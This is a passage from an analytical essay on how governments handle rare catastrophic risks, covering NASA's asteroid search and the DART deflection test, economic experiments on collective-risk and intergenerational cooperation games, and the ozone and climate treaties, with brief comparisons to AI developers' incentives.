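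In February 2026 NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, gave a lower figure of about 40% (The Washington Times, 2026). The figures differ partly because the total has to be estimated, since it includes asteroids nobody has discovered. Grav (2023) modelled past surveys and put the share discovered at about 38%.

NASA's main hope of catching up is NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will detect the heat of asteroids instead of the sunlight they reflect. This will let it find dark objects and look closer to the sun than telescopes on the ground can. In 2021 NASA expected the mission to cost at most $991 million and to launch in 2026. The project needed $174 million for the 2023 budget year but received $90 million. NASA then had to replan it, and the estimate rose to $1.6 billion, with a launch by June 2028. The increase would fund the existing search programme for nearly fifteen years.

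NASA was assembling the telescope in 2026 for a planned launch in September 2027, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. A photograph released that October shows technicians inspecting its sunshade (NASA, 2026). The mission aims to bring the catalogue to 90% within 10 to 12 years of operation. If it launches on time and achieves this, NASA would reach the target between 2037 and 2039, 17 to 19 years after the 2020 deadline.

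The Inspector General also found that only one full-time civil servant ran NASA's planetary defence office. The search for dangerous asteroids competes for money with scientific missions, which many scientists consider more valuable. So the search was short of money even though it was popular and required by law.

### Deflecting an asteroid

A catalogue of dangerous asteroids saves lives only if people can act on it. On 26 September 2022 NASA crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, a 170-metre asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos. NASA wanted to shorten each orbit by at least 73 seconds. The collision shortened it by 32 minutes, from 11 hours 55 minutes to 11 hours 23 minutes, as *NASA's asteroid-smashing DART spacecraft hit so hard* reports.

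The impact also changed the asteroid pair's path around the sun. *Direct detection of an asteroid's heliocentric deflection* (2026) puts the change in speed at 11.7 micrometres per second, give or take 1.3. Debris flying off the surface roughly doubled the push from the spacecraft.

Dimorphos has only about 1/200 of the pair's mass, so the same impact on a solitary asteroid of its size would change its speed by about 2.5 millimetres per second. In a straight line, that would displace it by 79 km a year. The change also alters the time each orbit takes, which makes the displacement about three times as large, or some 235 km a year. Moving the asteroid by the Earth's radius of 6,400 km would therefore take about 27 years. A heavier spacecraft, or several, could do it sooner, but none is waiting to launch. An early search matters so much because deflection can take decades.

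### The 2024 YR4 alert

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in late December 2024. It is about 61 metres across, large enough to destroy a city (Farnocchia, 2026, *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4*). NASA's rules require a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has at least a 1% chance of hitting the Earth. The asteroid passed that threshold on 27 January 2025. Two days later, the International Asteroid Warning Network sent its first formal warning to the United Nations (Space Daily, 2026, *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*).

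The estimated chance of an asteroid impact on 22 December 2032 rose to 3.1% and then fell almost to zero in February 2025. False alarms normally develop this way. At first astronomers know the orbit only roughly, so the asteroid's possible positions on that day form a long line, and the Earth covers a small part of it. As better measurements shorten the line, the Earth covers a larger share of it and the probability rises, until the line no longer touches the Earth and the probability drops to almost zero.

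Asteroid 2024 YR4 still had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon. Two astronomers obtained time on the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 and found that the asteroid will miss the Moon by 22,900 km (Strickland, 2026, *New data shows asteroid 2024 YR4 will narrowly miss the moon*).

The system therefore issued a warning within about five weeks of discovery, almost eight years before the possible impact. An asteroid of that size has about a twentieth the mass of Dimorphos, so governments might well have had time to build a spacecraft and deflect it. They never had to decide whether to try, who should pay or whose territory to put at risk if the attempt fell short. The system has also missed some asteroids until they were passing Earth or had already gone by. Astronomers discovered 2019 OK, which is at least 60 metres across, on the day it passed inside the Moon's orbit, and found 2020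 LD only after it had passed.

### What the search is worth

A common estimate is that an object larger than 1 km hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years. The Spaceguard workshop defined a global catastrophe as one that kills more than a quarter of the world's population. Before the search began, the yearly expected loss to today's American population would have been:

1. A quarter of 330 million people is 82.5 million deaths.
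2. Multiplied by a yearly probability of 1 in 500,000, that is 165 expected deaths a year.
3. At $10 million for each statistical life, the loss is $1.65 billion a year.

The search programme's 2025 budget of $41 million is a fortieth of that expected annual loss, so it would be worth paying if the search, together with deflection, prevented one in forty of the expected deaths. Astronomers have already achieved most of this benefit by finding about 95% of the large asteroids and ruling out impacts from them for the next century. The undiscovered 5% still represent an expected loss of about $89 million a year, and the same telescopes also find smaller objects.

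The answer depends on the value assigned to a life. In a 2005 review of Posner's *Catastrophe*, Wiener notes that Posner valued each life at only $50,000, on the premise that people would pay almost nothing to avoid very unlikely events. At that value, the original American loss falls to about $8 million a year, less than the budget. Counting the whole world's population brings it back up to $200 million. Wiener points out that economic theory does not support the $50,000 figure, because the value of a statistical life barely changes when a small risk becomes even smaller.

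The risk of extinction adds surprisingly little to the expected benefit of the search. If a 10 km asteroid hits Earth once every 100 million years and kills everyone, the expected loss is 3.3 American deaths a year, valued at $33 million. The search pays for itself mainly because of smaller impacts that humanity would survive.

The calculation also needs no discount rate. A large impact is rare, but it is as likely this year as in any other, so this year's spending protects against this year's risk. Asteroids are therefore a better test of whether governments will act on an improbable danger than of whether they will pay now to prevent harm that can come only much later.

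### Why the case was easy

One country could pay for the asteroid search on behalf of all the others. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished public goods that need everybody's effort, such as cutting emissions, from "best-shot" goods, which one party can supply alone. The Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015) classes asteroid defence as a best-shot good because one successful interception protects the whole planet. The United States expected to gain far more than the search cost, so it had reason to pay even if nobody else did. Countries may still wait for one another to supply a best-shot good, but a country as large and rich as the United States has a lot to lose by waiting.

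The search also did not threaten or restrict any industry, and it gave work to observatories and spacecraft builders. The physics was settled, so astronomers could calculate an orbit decades ahead and anyone with the data could check the answer. Progress was easy to measure because Congress could compare the percentage of asteroids found with the percentage it had asked for. After NASA missed the deadline, Congress required it to report every year until it finds 90%.

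Deflecting asteroids is harder than searching for them. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, warned that technology for diverting asteroids could be more dangerous than the asteroids, because anyone who can steer one away from the Earth may also be able to steer one towards it. Wiener and Hamilton add that a gradual deflection moves the expected point of impact across the Earth's surface, so it can increase the risk to one country while saving another. A country that tried and failed would be liable for the damage on the ground. The Limited Test Ban Treaty also forbids nuclear explosions in space, even to stop an asteroid. Governments would need one another's consent on these matters.

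### The tragedy of the uncommons

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, gives three reasons why people mismanage rare catastrophes, which he calls the "uncommons". The first is unavailability. People judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and they have none to recall for a very rare catastrophe. The second is mass numbing, in which concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims and may even shrink when the number is enormous. The third is underdeterrence. The threat of lawsuits and prison normally makes people careful about creating risks, but it loses its force if the catastrophe would destroy the courts.

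Asteroids fit the first reason best. Gerrard and Barber observed in *Asteroids and Comets* that nobody in recorded history was confirmed to have died from an impact, and Congress did not fund the Spaceguard telescopes. The comet of 1994 then gave people a vivid example without harming them. They got another in 2013, when an 18-metre object exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia and injured more than 1,000 people.

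There is less evidence of mass numbing. In a Pew survey that the Inspector General cites, six in ten Americans said that monitoring asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about such risks. Experts did worry first, but the public seems to have followed. Underdeterrence does not apply, because nobody causes natural asteroids. Wiener's account therefore explains the slow start better than the later progress, and NASA missed the 2020 deadline more because of its budget than because of public indifference.

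AI lacks most of the features that made asteroids an easy problem. Safety research is partly a best-shot good, since one country could pay for a method that every developer might use. But every developer needs to show restraint, because a single careless one could endanger everyone. Safety rules can also reduce powerful companies' sales and slow them down, so they have a reason to resist. No theory predicts what a future AI system will do as reliably as Newton's laws predict an orbit, and regulators have no agreed list of dangerous systems to check. Underdeterrence is irrelevant to natural asteroids but applies fully to AI developers, because nobody could sue a company after human extinction.

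## Laboratory experiments on shared and future losses

The United States could pay for the asteroid search alone, but preventing other dangers requires many countries or companies to contribute. Researchers have recreated free-riding and delayed benefits in games played for small amounts of real money, where they can change one condition and keep the rest the same.

### Reaching a shared target

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) introduced a game in which six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps the money they have left. If it falls short, they lose it all with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, which they know in advance.

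A fair share is €20, so a player who gives it in a successful group goes home with €20. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps €4 on average when the probability of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Reaching the target therefore pays at 90%, makes no difference at 50% and loses money at 10%.

Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk of loss was 90%, one of ten at 50% and none at 10%. The failures at 10% made financial sense, but at 90% every player would have done better if the group had shared the cost equally and reached the target.

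Later groups often did better. *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues, 2020) repeated the 90% version without mentioning climate change, and 8 of 12 groups succeeded. In a similar game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 9 of 10 groups succeeded. Players in that game could propose a group target and make non-binding pledges to contribute. Communication probably helped, as it did in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), though there it had no effect on committed free-riders.

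### One round of the threshold game

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, used a game in which each player pays only once, which makes the incentives easy to calculate. Ten players have €31 each and can buy chips for the group under these rules:

- Each player can buy ten cheap chips at €0.10 and ten expensive ones at €1.
- Every chip that anyone buys pays €0.05 to each of the ten players.
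- If the group buys fewer than 150 chips, each player loses €15.

The number of chips needed to prevent the loss is the threshold. The obvious plan is for everyone to buy 15 chips, ten cheap and five expensive, for €6. The possible results are:

1. If all ten players follow the plan, each ends with 31 − 6 + (150 × 0.05) = €32.50.
2. If one player buys nothing while the others buy 15 each, the group has only 135 chips. The free-rider ends with 31 + (135 × 0.05) − 15 = €22.75.
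3. If nobody buys anything, each player ends with 31 − 15 = €16. One player acting alone can buy at most 20 chips, which would not prevent the loss, so buying them only wastes money.

In this game, a player does better by paying as long as the others pay, unlike in the two-country game described earlier, where each country did better by not paying, whatever the other did. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice. In one, everyone buys 15 chips, and in the other, nobody buys any. This is a coordination problem because the players want the same outcome and need only trust one another enough to choose it.

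Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips. To be sure of avoiding disaster, everyone must buy all 20 chips, which costs each player €11. Each player then ends with €30, far better than €16. But a player who leaves out the ten expensive chips saves €10. The group then has 190 chips, so the probability of disaster rises from zero to 10%. The player loses €1.50 on average from this added risk and €0.50 in payments from the chips, so is €8 better off.

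Every player has the same incentive not to buy the expensive chips, and if none of them do, the group has only 100 chips and disaster is certain. The cheap chips then prevent nothing, so a selfish player stops buying those too. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the coordination problem back into a dilemma.

How much uncertainty the players can tolerate follows from the value of one more chip. If the possible thresholds span R chips, one more chip lowers the probability of disaster by 1/R. It is worth 15/R + 0.05 to the player who buys it, and an expensive one costs €1. Buying it therefore pays only if

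R ≤ 15 / (1 − 0.05) = 15.8 chips.

### What players did when the threshold was uncertain

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the first version of the game on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, with ten groups of ten in each of four treatments. When the threshold and the loss were both known, eight groups avoided the loss. The other two failed because one player in each gave much less than promised. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded.

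When the threshold was uncertain, somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, players were more generous than the theory predicts, but only one group reduced the probability of disaster, and only to 93%. On average, players proposed that their group buy 166 chips, pledged about 158 between them and bought 77. When the threshold was certain, they proposed 152 and bought 151. Players facing an uncertain threshold told the researchers that they used proposals partly to encourage others to contribute.

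In a second paper, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), they tested the dividing line of 15.8 chips:

| Possible thresholds | Value of the last chip to its buyer (cost: €1) | Groups that removed all risk | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
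| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between a threshold range of 10 chips and one of 20, as the theory predicted. With the range of 10, six groups left some risk of disaster, but each still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of the 2012 paper so exactly that they probably come from the same groups, and therefore do not count as a replication.

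Hurlstone and colleagues provide a more independent test, with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six played for ten rounds with $40 each and lost 90% of their remaining money if their contributions fell short of a threshold. The average chance of avoiding disaster was 90% when the threshold was $120, but 42% when it could be anywhere between $0 and $240. Uncertainty did less damage than in the German experiment, perhaps partly because players could watch one another's payments and respond. The range also began at zero, so every dollar reduced the risk, whereas the first 100 chips in the German game had no effect on it.

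Some groups received a warning halfway through the game that narrowed the range. Learning that the threshold was between $84 and $156 did not help, and those groups had a 38% chance of success. Learning that it was between $108 and $132 raised later contributions significantly, and those groups had a 61% chance of success. With only ten groups in each treatment, the difference between 61% and 42% could be luck. Players given the narrower range could have removed all risk by paying $22 each, but most groups aimed for $20 each, which left an even chance of disaster.

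### Rewards for later generations

*Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (Jacquet 2013) describes an experiment on delay. Groups of six players again had €40 each and a joint target of €120, but reaching it would now earn each player a further €45. Some groups would receive this money the next day and others seven weeks later. For the remaining groups, the researchers would spend it planting oak trees, which would benefit the climate decades later but bring the players nothing personally.

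None of the 11 groups in the oak-tree version reached the target, although one collected €116. The seven-week delay had a weaker effect. At the 7% yearly discount rate that American agencies use, seven weeks would reduce the value of €45 by about 40 cents, so ordinary discounting would hardly change the decision.

The oak-tree version changed both when the benefit arrived and who received it. A player who contributed €20 could gain €25 when the reward was cash, but could only lose the €20 when it was trees. The complete failure therefore shows more about people's willingness to pay for strangers than about their impatience. Jochem Marotzke, one of the experimenters, concluded in *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) that climate protection will work only if those who make the effort also get a short-term material benefit. Experiments on voting suggest that his conclusion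 is too pessimistic.

### Median voting

Oliver Hauser and colleagues introduced a game in 2014 in which successive groups, called generations, inherit a resource. Players who take too much destroy it for everyone who comes later, and later players have no way to reward or punish them. When players decided individually how much to take, the resource was almost always destroyed, mainly because a minority took far more than their share. Groups consistently preserved it when a vote decided how much everyone took.

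*Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023) repeated the experiment online with 415 people. Each generation has five players and a pool of 100 units. Each player can take up to 20 units, worth 5 cents each. If the group takes 40 or fewer, the pool refills. Otherwise, it stays empty forever. After each generation there is a 70% chance of another. A selfish player who takes 20 units earns $1, while one who takes a sustainable share of 8 earns 40 cents and gets nothing in return for the 60 cents given up.

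In the voting version, each of the five players proposes an amount, and everyone receives the median (middle) proposal. Suppose the players propose 3, 6, 8, 15 and 20. If they took those amounts individually, the total would be 52 and the pool would be lost. Under median voting, each takes 8, the total is 40 and the pool refills. The players who proposed 15 and 20 have no more influence than if they had each proposed 9.

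Balmford and colleagues also told some groups only that the threshold was between 30 and 50 units. The percentages of generations that refilled their pool were:

| | Known threshold | Uncertain threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Individual choice | 16.7% | 23.1% |
| Median voting | 87.5% | 84.6% |

Voting worked partly by changing what people chose. The researchers calculated what would have happened if the median choice of players who had not voted had applied to everyone. With a known threshold, this raised the success rate only from 19% to 33%, whereas groups that voted reached 90%. Many people are conditional cooperators, who will make a sacrifice if they expect others to do the same, and a binding vote gives them that assurance. With an uncertain threshold, overruling the greediest players explained more of the improvement.

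Uncertainty did little harm in this game, but there was less cooperation for it to reduce. Even with a known threshold, restraint never benefited the person who exercised it, so players had no selfish reason to cooperate. The test was also lenient because the true threshold was always 40. A group that took 40 units counted as a success even though it knew the threshold might be 30.

The benefit of voting seems well supported. Colin Camerer and colleagues included Hauser's experiment in a 2018 project to replicate social-science studies published in *Nature* and *Science*, and Balmford and colleagues cite that project as evidence that voting reliably sustains cooperation. But Hauser's group found that voting fails unless it binds everyone. If three players agree to take 8 units each and the other two take 20 each, the total is 64. Even if the three took nothing, the total would be 40, only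 just low enough to save the pool.

Other researchers have tried different remedies. Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, let players punish members of their own generation, with partial success. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, gave players a 50% chance of inheriting the resource themselves. This increased cooperation, except when players also heard recordings of people chatting, which may have made the group seem larger. Testori (2026), in *When money is not enough*, reports two experiments with more than 2,200 people in total. Knowing that their decisions would affect a future generation made players more likely to choose sustainably.

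### From players to states and companies

An obvious objection is that the stakes were small, since most of these players could win or lose no more than the price of a few meals. Balmford and colleagues cite evidence that the size of the stakes makes little difference in such games. That evidence helps when comparing a $1 game with a $10 game, but it is little help in predicting whether a government would give up a percentage of national income. Balmford and colleagues also acknowledge that people's behaviour in public-goods games does not consistently predict what they do about the climate.

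The players also spend their own money, whereas politicians spend other people's and have to be re-elected. Balmford and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Manfred Milinski and others, whose experiment showed that cooperation can fall when elected representatives decide for their group. In median voting, everyone who must obey the result votes directly. Countries have no such vote among themselves, and a national vote cannot bind foreign governments or companies.

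Countries also differ in wealth. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a 2018 study, used Milinski's original game but gave players between €20 and €60 each, and the poorer players bore an unfair share of the cost. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another experiment in which poor players had to pay the maximum for three rounds while rich players paid nothing. Rich players still gave much less when they were free to choose, but groups did much better once players could make pledges.

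The games leave out lobbying and rivalry for power. Players care about the money they take home, but an AI company may also care about staying ahead of its competitors. In the chip game with a known threshold, a free-rider ends up €9.75 worse off than someone who pays. If free-riding also won more than €9.75 worth of customers from the other players, the known threshold would no longer deter it. A company that doubted the warning might value those customers, but one certain that the disaster would destroy it too would not.

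These differences make the success rates poor forecasts of how states will behave. Comparisons within each experiment are more useful because the treatments used similar players and stakes. They show that uncertainty can undermine cooperation even among people who face no lobbying and understand exactly what they could lose.

### When the date and threshold are both disputed

Fernández Domingos and colleagues tested what happens when players do not know how long they have. In all versions of their game, the target was €120 in experimental money and the game lasted ten rounds on average. In one version it could end from round 8 onwards, and in another from round 6. Players responded to the uncertainty by giving earlier, which is encouraging for dangers with an uncertain date. But their contributions became more unequal, and fewer groups reached the target when the game could end after six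 rounds. To reach it by then, the six players together had to give €20 a round, rather than the €12 needed over ten rounds, and they could give at most €24.

None of these experiments made both the date and the threshold uncertain. Together they suggest that if both were uncertain, a few worried participants would pay early, others would promise more than they gave, and the total would probably fall short. Advanced AI involves both uncertainties, since forecasters disagree about when it will arrive and nobody knows how much safety work would be enough.

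Two features of existential risk could change this prediction. First, the loss is much larger than in the games, and by the formula above, a large enough loss makes cooperation worthwhile despite the uncertainty. With a range of 100 chips, the loss would have to be at least €95 instead of €15. Second, people may doubt that the danger is real, which has the opposite effect. A player who thinks there is a 10% chance that the €15 loss is real will count it as €1.50. Leaving out the five expensive chips then saves €5 and costs €1.75 on average, so the player has no financial reason to contribute them even when the threshold is known. The games cannot show which effect would be stronger for a government that only partly believes a warning.

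More research could narrow the disagreement, but the results on early warnings suggest that the disagreement would have to shrink a great deal. Hurlstone and colleagues note that the best way to locate a threshold is to get closer to it, but by then there may be too little time left to respond.

Governments could instead change the payoffs. When the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, a player could gain at most €8 by holding back while everyone else paid in full. A penalty of more than €8 would remove that temptation even if no one knew where the threshold was. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend this kind of enforcement and cite the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that do not join.

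## The ozone and climate treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Barrett and Dannenberg cite as a model of enforcement, has ended nearly all use of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments began negotiating over climate change soon afterwards, but greenhouse gas emissions are still close to their record high. Both dangers build up over decades, and each country's pollution harms every other country, so the argument from neglect implies that governments would fail in both cases.

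### Ozone: from spray cans to Montreal

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause many more skin cancers. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. CFCs drift in the lower atmosphere for decades without reacting. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), ultraviolet light breaks them apart once they reach the upper stratosphere. This releases chlorine atoms, each of which destroys many ozone molecules.

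The United States, which accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use, reacted first, and its response took four years. American consumers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, as the law professor Sunstein recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). An executive at DuPont, the largest CFC producer, told senators that the theory was "purely speculative", but in 1978 the EPA banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential spray cans. Aerosol production fell by nearly 95%.

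European governments thought the evidence too weak and preferred voluntary codes. Britain earned foreign exchange from CFC exports, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries, another of the largest producers. As American emissions fell, Europe became the main source. American enthusiasm also faded after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980, and in 1982 some American negotiators said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. In 1983 the United States changed course again and asked other countries to copy its ban, which would require little change from Americans because they already obeyed it.

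In 1985 countries adopted the Vienna Convention on protecting the ozone layer, but concrete obligations came only with the protocol that followed, according to Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). That year British scientists reported that ozone was thinning over Antarctica each spring. It had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. An international assessment in 1986 concluded that further growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. DuPont, which was making progress with substitutes, then publicly backed an international freeze.

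More than sixty countries met in Montreal in September 1987. The United States had proposed cutting CFCs by 95% and the European Community wanted only a freeze, so they compromised on a 50% cut by 1998. Developing countries could increase their use for ten years before they had to reduce it, and richer countries set up a fund to help them, initially of $400 million. The Montreal Protocol came into force in 1989.

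### Tightening and recovery

In London in 1990, members agreed to phase out several CFCs completely. The European Community now pressed for a firm timetable, which led to an agreement to end CFC production and use by 2000. Imperial Chemical Industries had realised that it, too, could sell substitutes.

Members can tighten the limits on a chemical the protocol already covers through an "adjustment", which binds every member about six months later without new ratification. To add a new chemical, they need an amendment, which each country must ratify. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many cooling systems. HFCs do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, and countries promised to cut their use by 80% by 2047. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment*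 (2026). Use took about seven years to start falling, even though a working treaty, a fund and trained officials were already in place.

Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, the Ozone Secretariat reported after the members' meeting in November 2026. The latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025). NASA now expects the Antarctic recovery in the 2070s. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

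The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992 (WMO, 2026), while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because of an unusually strong polar vortex. Paul Newman, a leading ozone researcher, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels were still at their 2000 peak, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026).

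A more serious problem is that the protocol exempts chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that emissions of these chemicals are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together with space debris, these emissions could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

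The fund's budget is also shrinking. It was $965 million for 2024–2026, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had recommended about the same for 2027–2029, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Members agreed on $695 million, nearly half of it unspent money from earlier years.

### Climate: from the 1988 warnings to 2026

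A scientist linked carbon dioxide to warming in 1896, but governments took up the subject only in the late 1980s. In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told American senators that human-caused warming had begun. That December the UN General Assembly called climate change a "common concern of mankind" and asked for a global response.

More than 180 countries signed the Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992. It aimed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but set no numerical limits, because the United States resisted them. In 1995, members agreed to negotiate numerical limits. Before they finished, the US Senate resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the country should not sign a treaty that would seriously harm its economy or that set no limits for developing countries.

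The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required rich countries to bring their combined emissions about 5% below the 1990 level by 2008–2012, with a 7% cut for the United States, but set no limits for China or India. The Senate had already objected to such an arrangement. Several targets were easier to meet than they looked. Russia, for example, only had to stay at its 1990 level, and its emissions had already fallen 30% below that in the economic collapse after communism. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. It came into force in 2005, after Russia ratified it. Canada withdrew in 2011.

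In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C, but each country chooses its own emissions pledge, renews it every five years and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement came into force in 2016. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in early 2026.

The UN Environment Programme's 2026 report puts 2025 emissions at about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, slightly less than in 2024, but the estimate is too uncertain to show whether emissions have peaked, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). Current policies would lead to 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Keeping current pledges and making similar efforts afterwards would lower that to 2.6°C, and also meeting net-zero targets would lower it to about 2.1°C. To come as close as possible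 to the 1.5°C goal, the world would have to cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges add up to a cut of 11% to 15%.

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century* (2026). Governments cannot agree on when to publish the next major scientific report. Gândul's *Următorul raport ONU despre încălzirea globală, în impas* describes a deadlock of almost three years, which could leave negotiators without an up-to-date assessment when they review progress in 2028.

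### How long the two responses took

| | Ozone | Climate |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 1974 | 1988 |
| Convention without limits | 1985 | 1992 |
| First binding limits agreed | 1987, after 13 years | 1997, after 9 years |
| Limits in force | 1989, 2 years later | 2005, 8 years later |
| Response time | 15 years | 17 years |
| Result by 2026 | 99.5% of the chemicals phased out | Emissions near their record |

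The two response times are almost the same, and climate negotiators agreed on binding limits faster. The outcomes differ because the Montreal Protocol bound the largest polluters and grew stricter, whereas no binding treaty limit on United States or Chinese emissions has ever come into force. A measure can therefore take effect promptly and still not prevent the harm.

Climate change also shows what it means to run out of time. According to the UN report, countries can no longer prevent warming from exceeding 1.5°C for decades. They could still bring temperatures back down, but this would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air.

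### What each treaty was worth to the United States

Sunstein's explanation is that the United States followed its own interests in both cases. Sunstein sets official estimates for the Montreal Protocol beside figures for Kyoto from William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer (in billions of dollars, at 1985 prices for Montreal and 1990 prices for Kyoto):

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net benefit |
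|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all members comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| Montreal cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| Kyoto, all members comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto cuts by the US alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The United States could expect $170 in benefits for every dollar it spent on the Montreal Protocol, or $65 if no other country took part. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefit of acting alone sixtyfold, the cuts would still have paid for themselves. For Kyoto, the expected benefit to the United States was about 4 cents per dollar. In the two-country game described earlier, ozone corresponds to the case in which each country gains by paying, whatever the other does. Kyoto looked worse for the United States than the ordinary collective-action problem, because the country expected to lose even if everyone cooperated.

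These calculations affected policy. Reagan's budget office opposed the strict controls on CFCs that the EPA wanted, until a study by the Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of the controls. The Senate had already voted 80 to 2 for strong action.

A treaty was still necessary because American cuts alone would mostly have postponed the damage. Forecasters expected the ozone layer to lose 15.7% of its ozone by 2050 without controls, 10.4% if only the United States made cuts, and 1.9% under the treaty. By 2100, they expected the loss to reach 50% without controls, 49% with American cuts alone, and 1.2% under the treaty. American cuts would have made so little difference by then because other countries would have produced most of the CFCs.

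Many of the benefits were also remote. The EPA projected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 if nothing was done. According to a later estimate based on a Canadian study, the protocol would prevent only 333,500 such deaths worldwide by 2060. Either the EPA was far too pessimistic or most of the deaths it projected were more than seventy years away. Sunstein notes that analysts chose a fairly low discount rate, which gave those later deaths more weight. So a government acted on a danger whose worst effects were generations away, but it also expected cheap measures to bring a gain sooner.

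The figures for Kyoto are less reliable. Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of the American cost run from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission permits, and the benefits depend heavily on the discount rate. Even so, the lowest cost is more than seven times the estimated benefit. The economist Scott Barrett calculated in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (1998) that the benefits to the world as a whole should exceed the costs if countries made the cuts where they were cheapest, but he doubted that they would.

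The $12 billion also reflects Kyoto's small effect on warming, not the full value of preventing climate change. Nordhaus and Boyer put the worldwide damage from climate change at about $4 trillion in present value, but expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. Sunstein is therefore comparing an ozone treaty that could nearly solve its problem with a climate treaty that would do little to solve its own. A stricter climate treaty that included China and India would have cost more but might have been a better bargain, and Sunstein believes a well-designed one would benefit the world.

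### Producers, substitutes, trade and voters

The costs differed so much largely because CFCs were a minor product. A few large chemical companies made most of them, and they were not especially profitable. People could give up spray cans without much hardship, and by 1986 producers were close to having safe replacements for other uses. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from power stations, cars, farms, factories and forests. Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, criticised Sunstein for underestimating how much this difference matters, since climate policy has to change far more activities, and more deeply.

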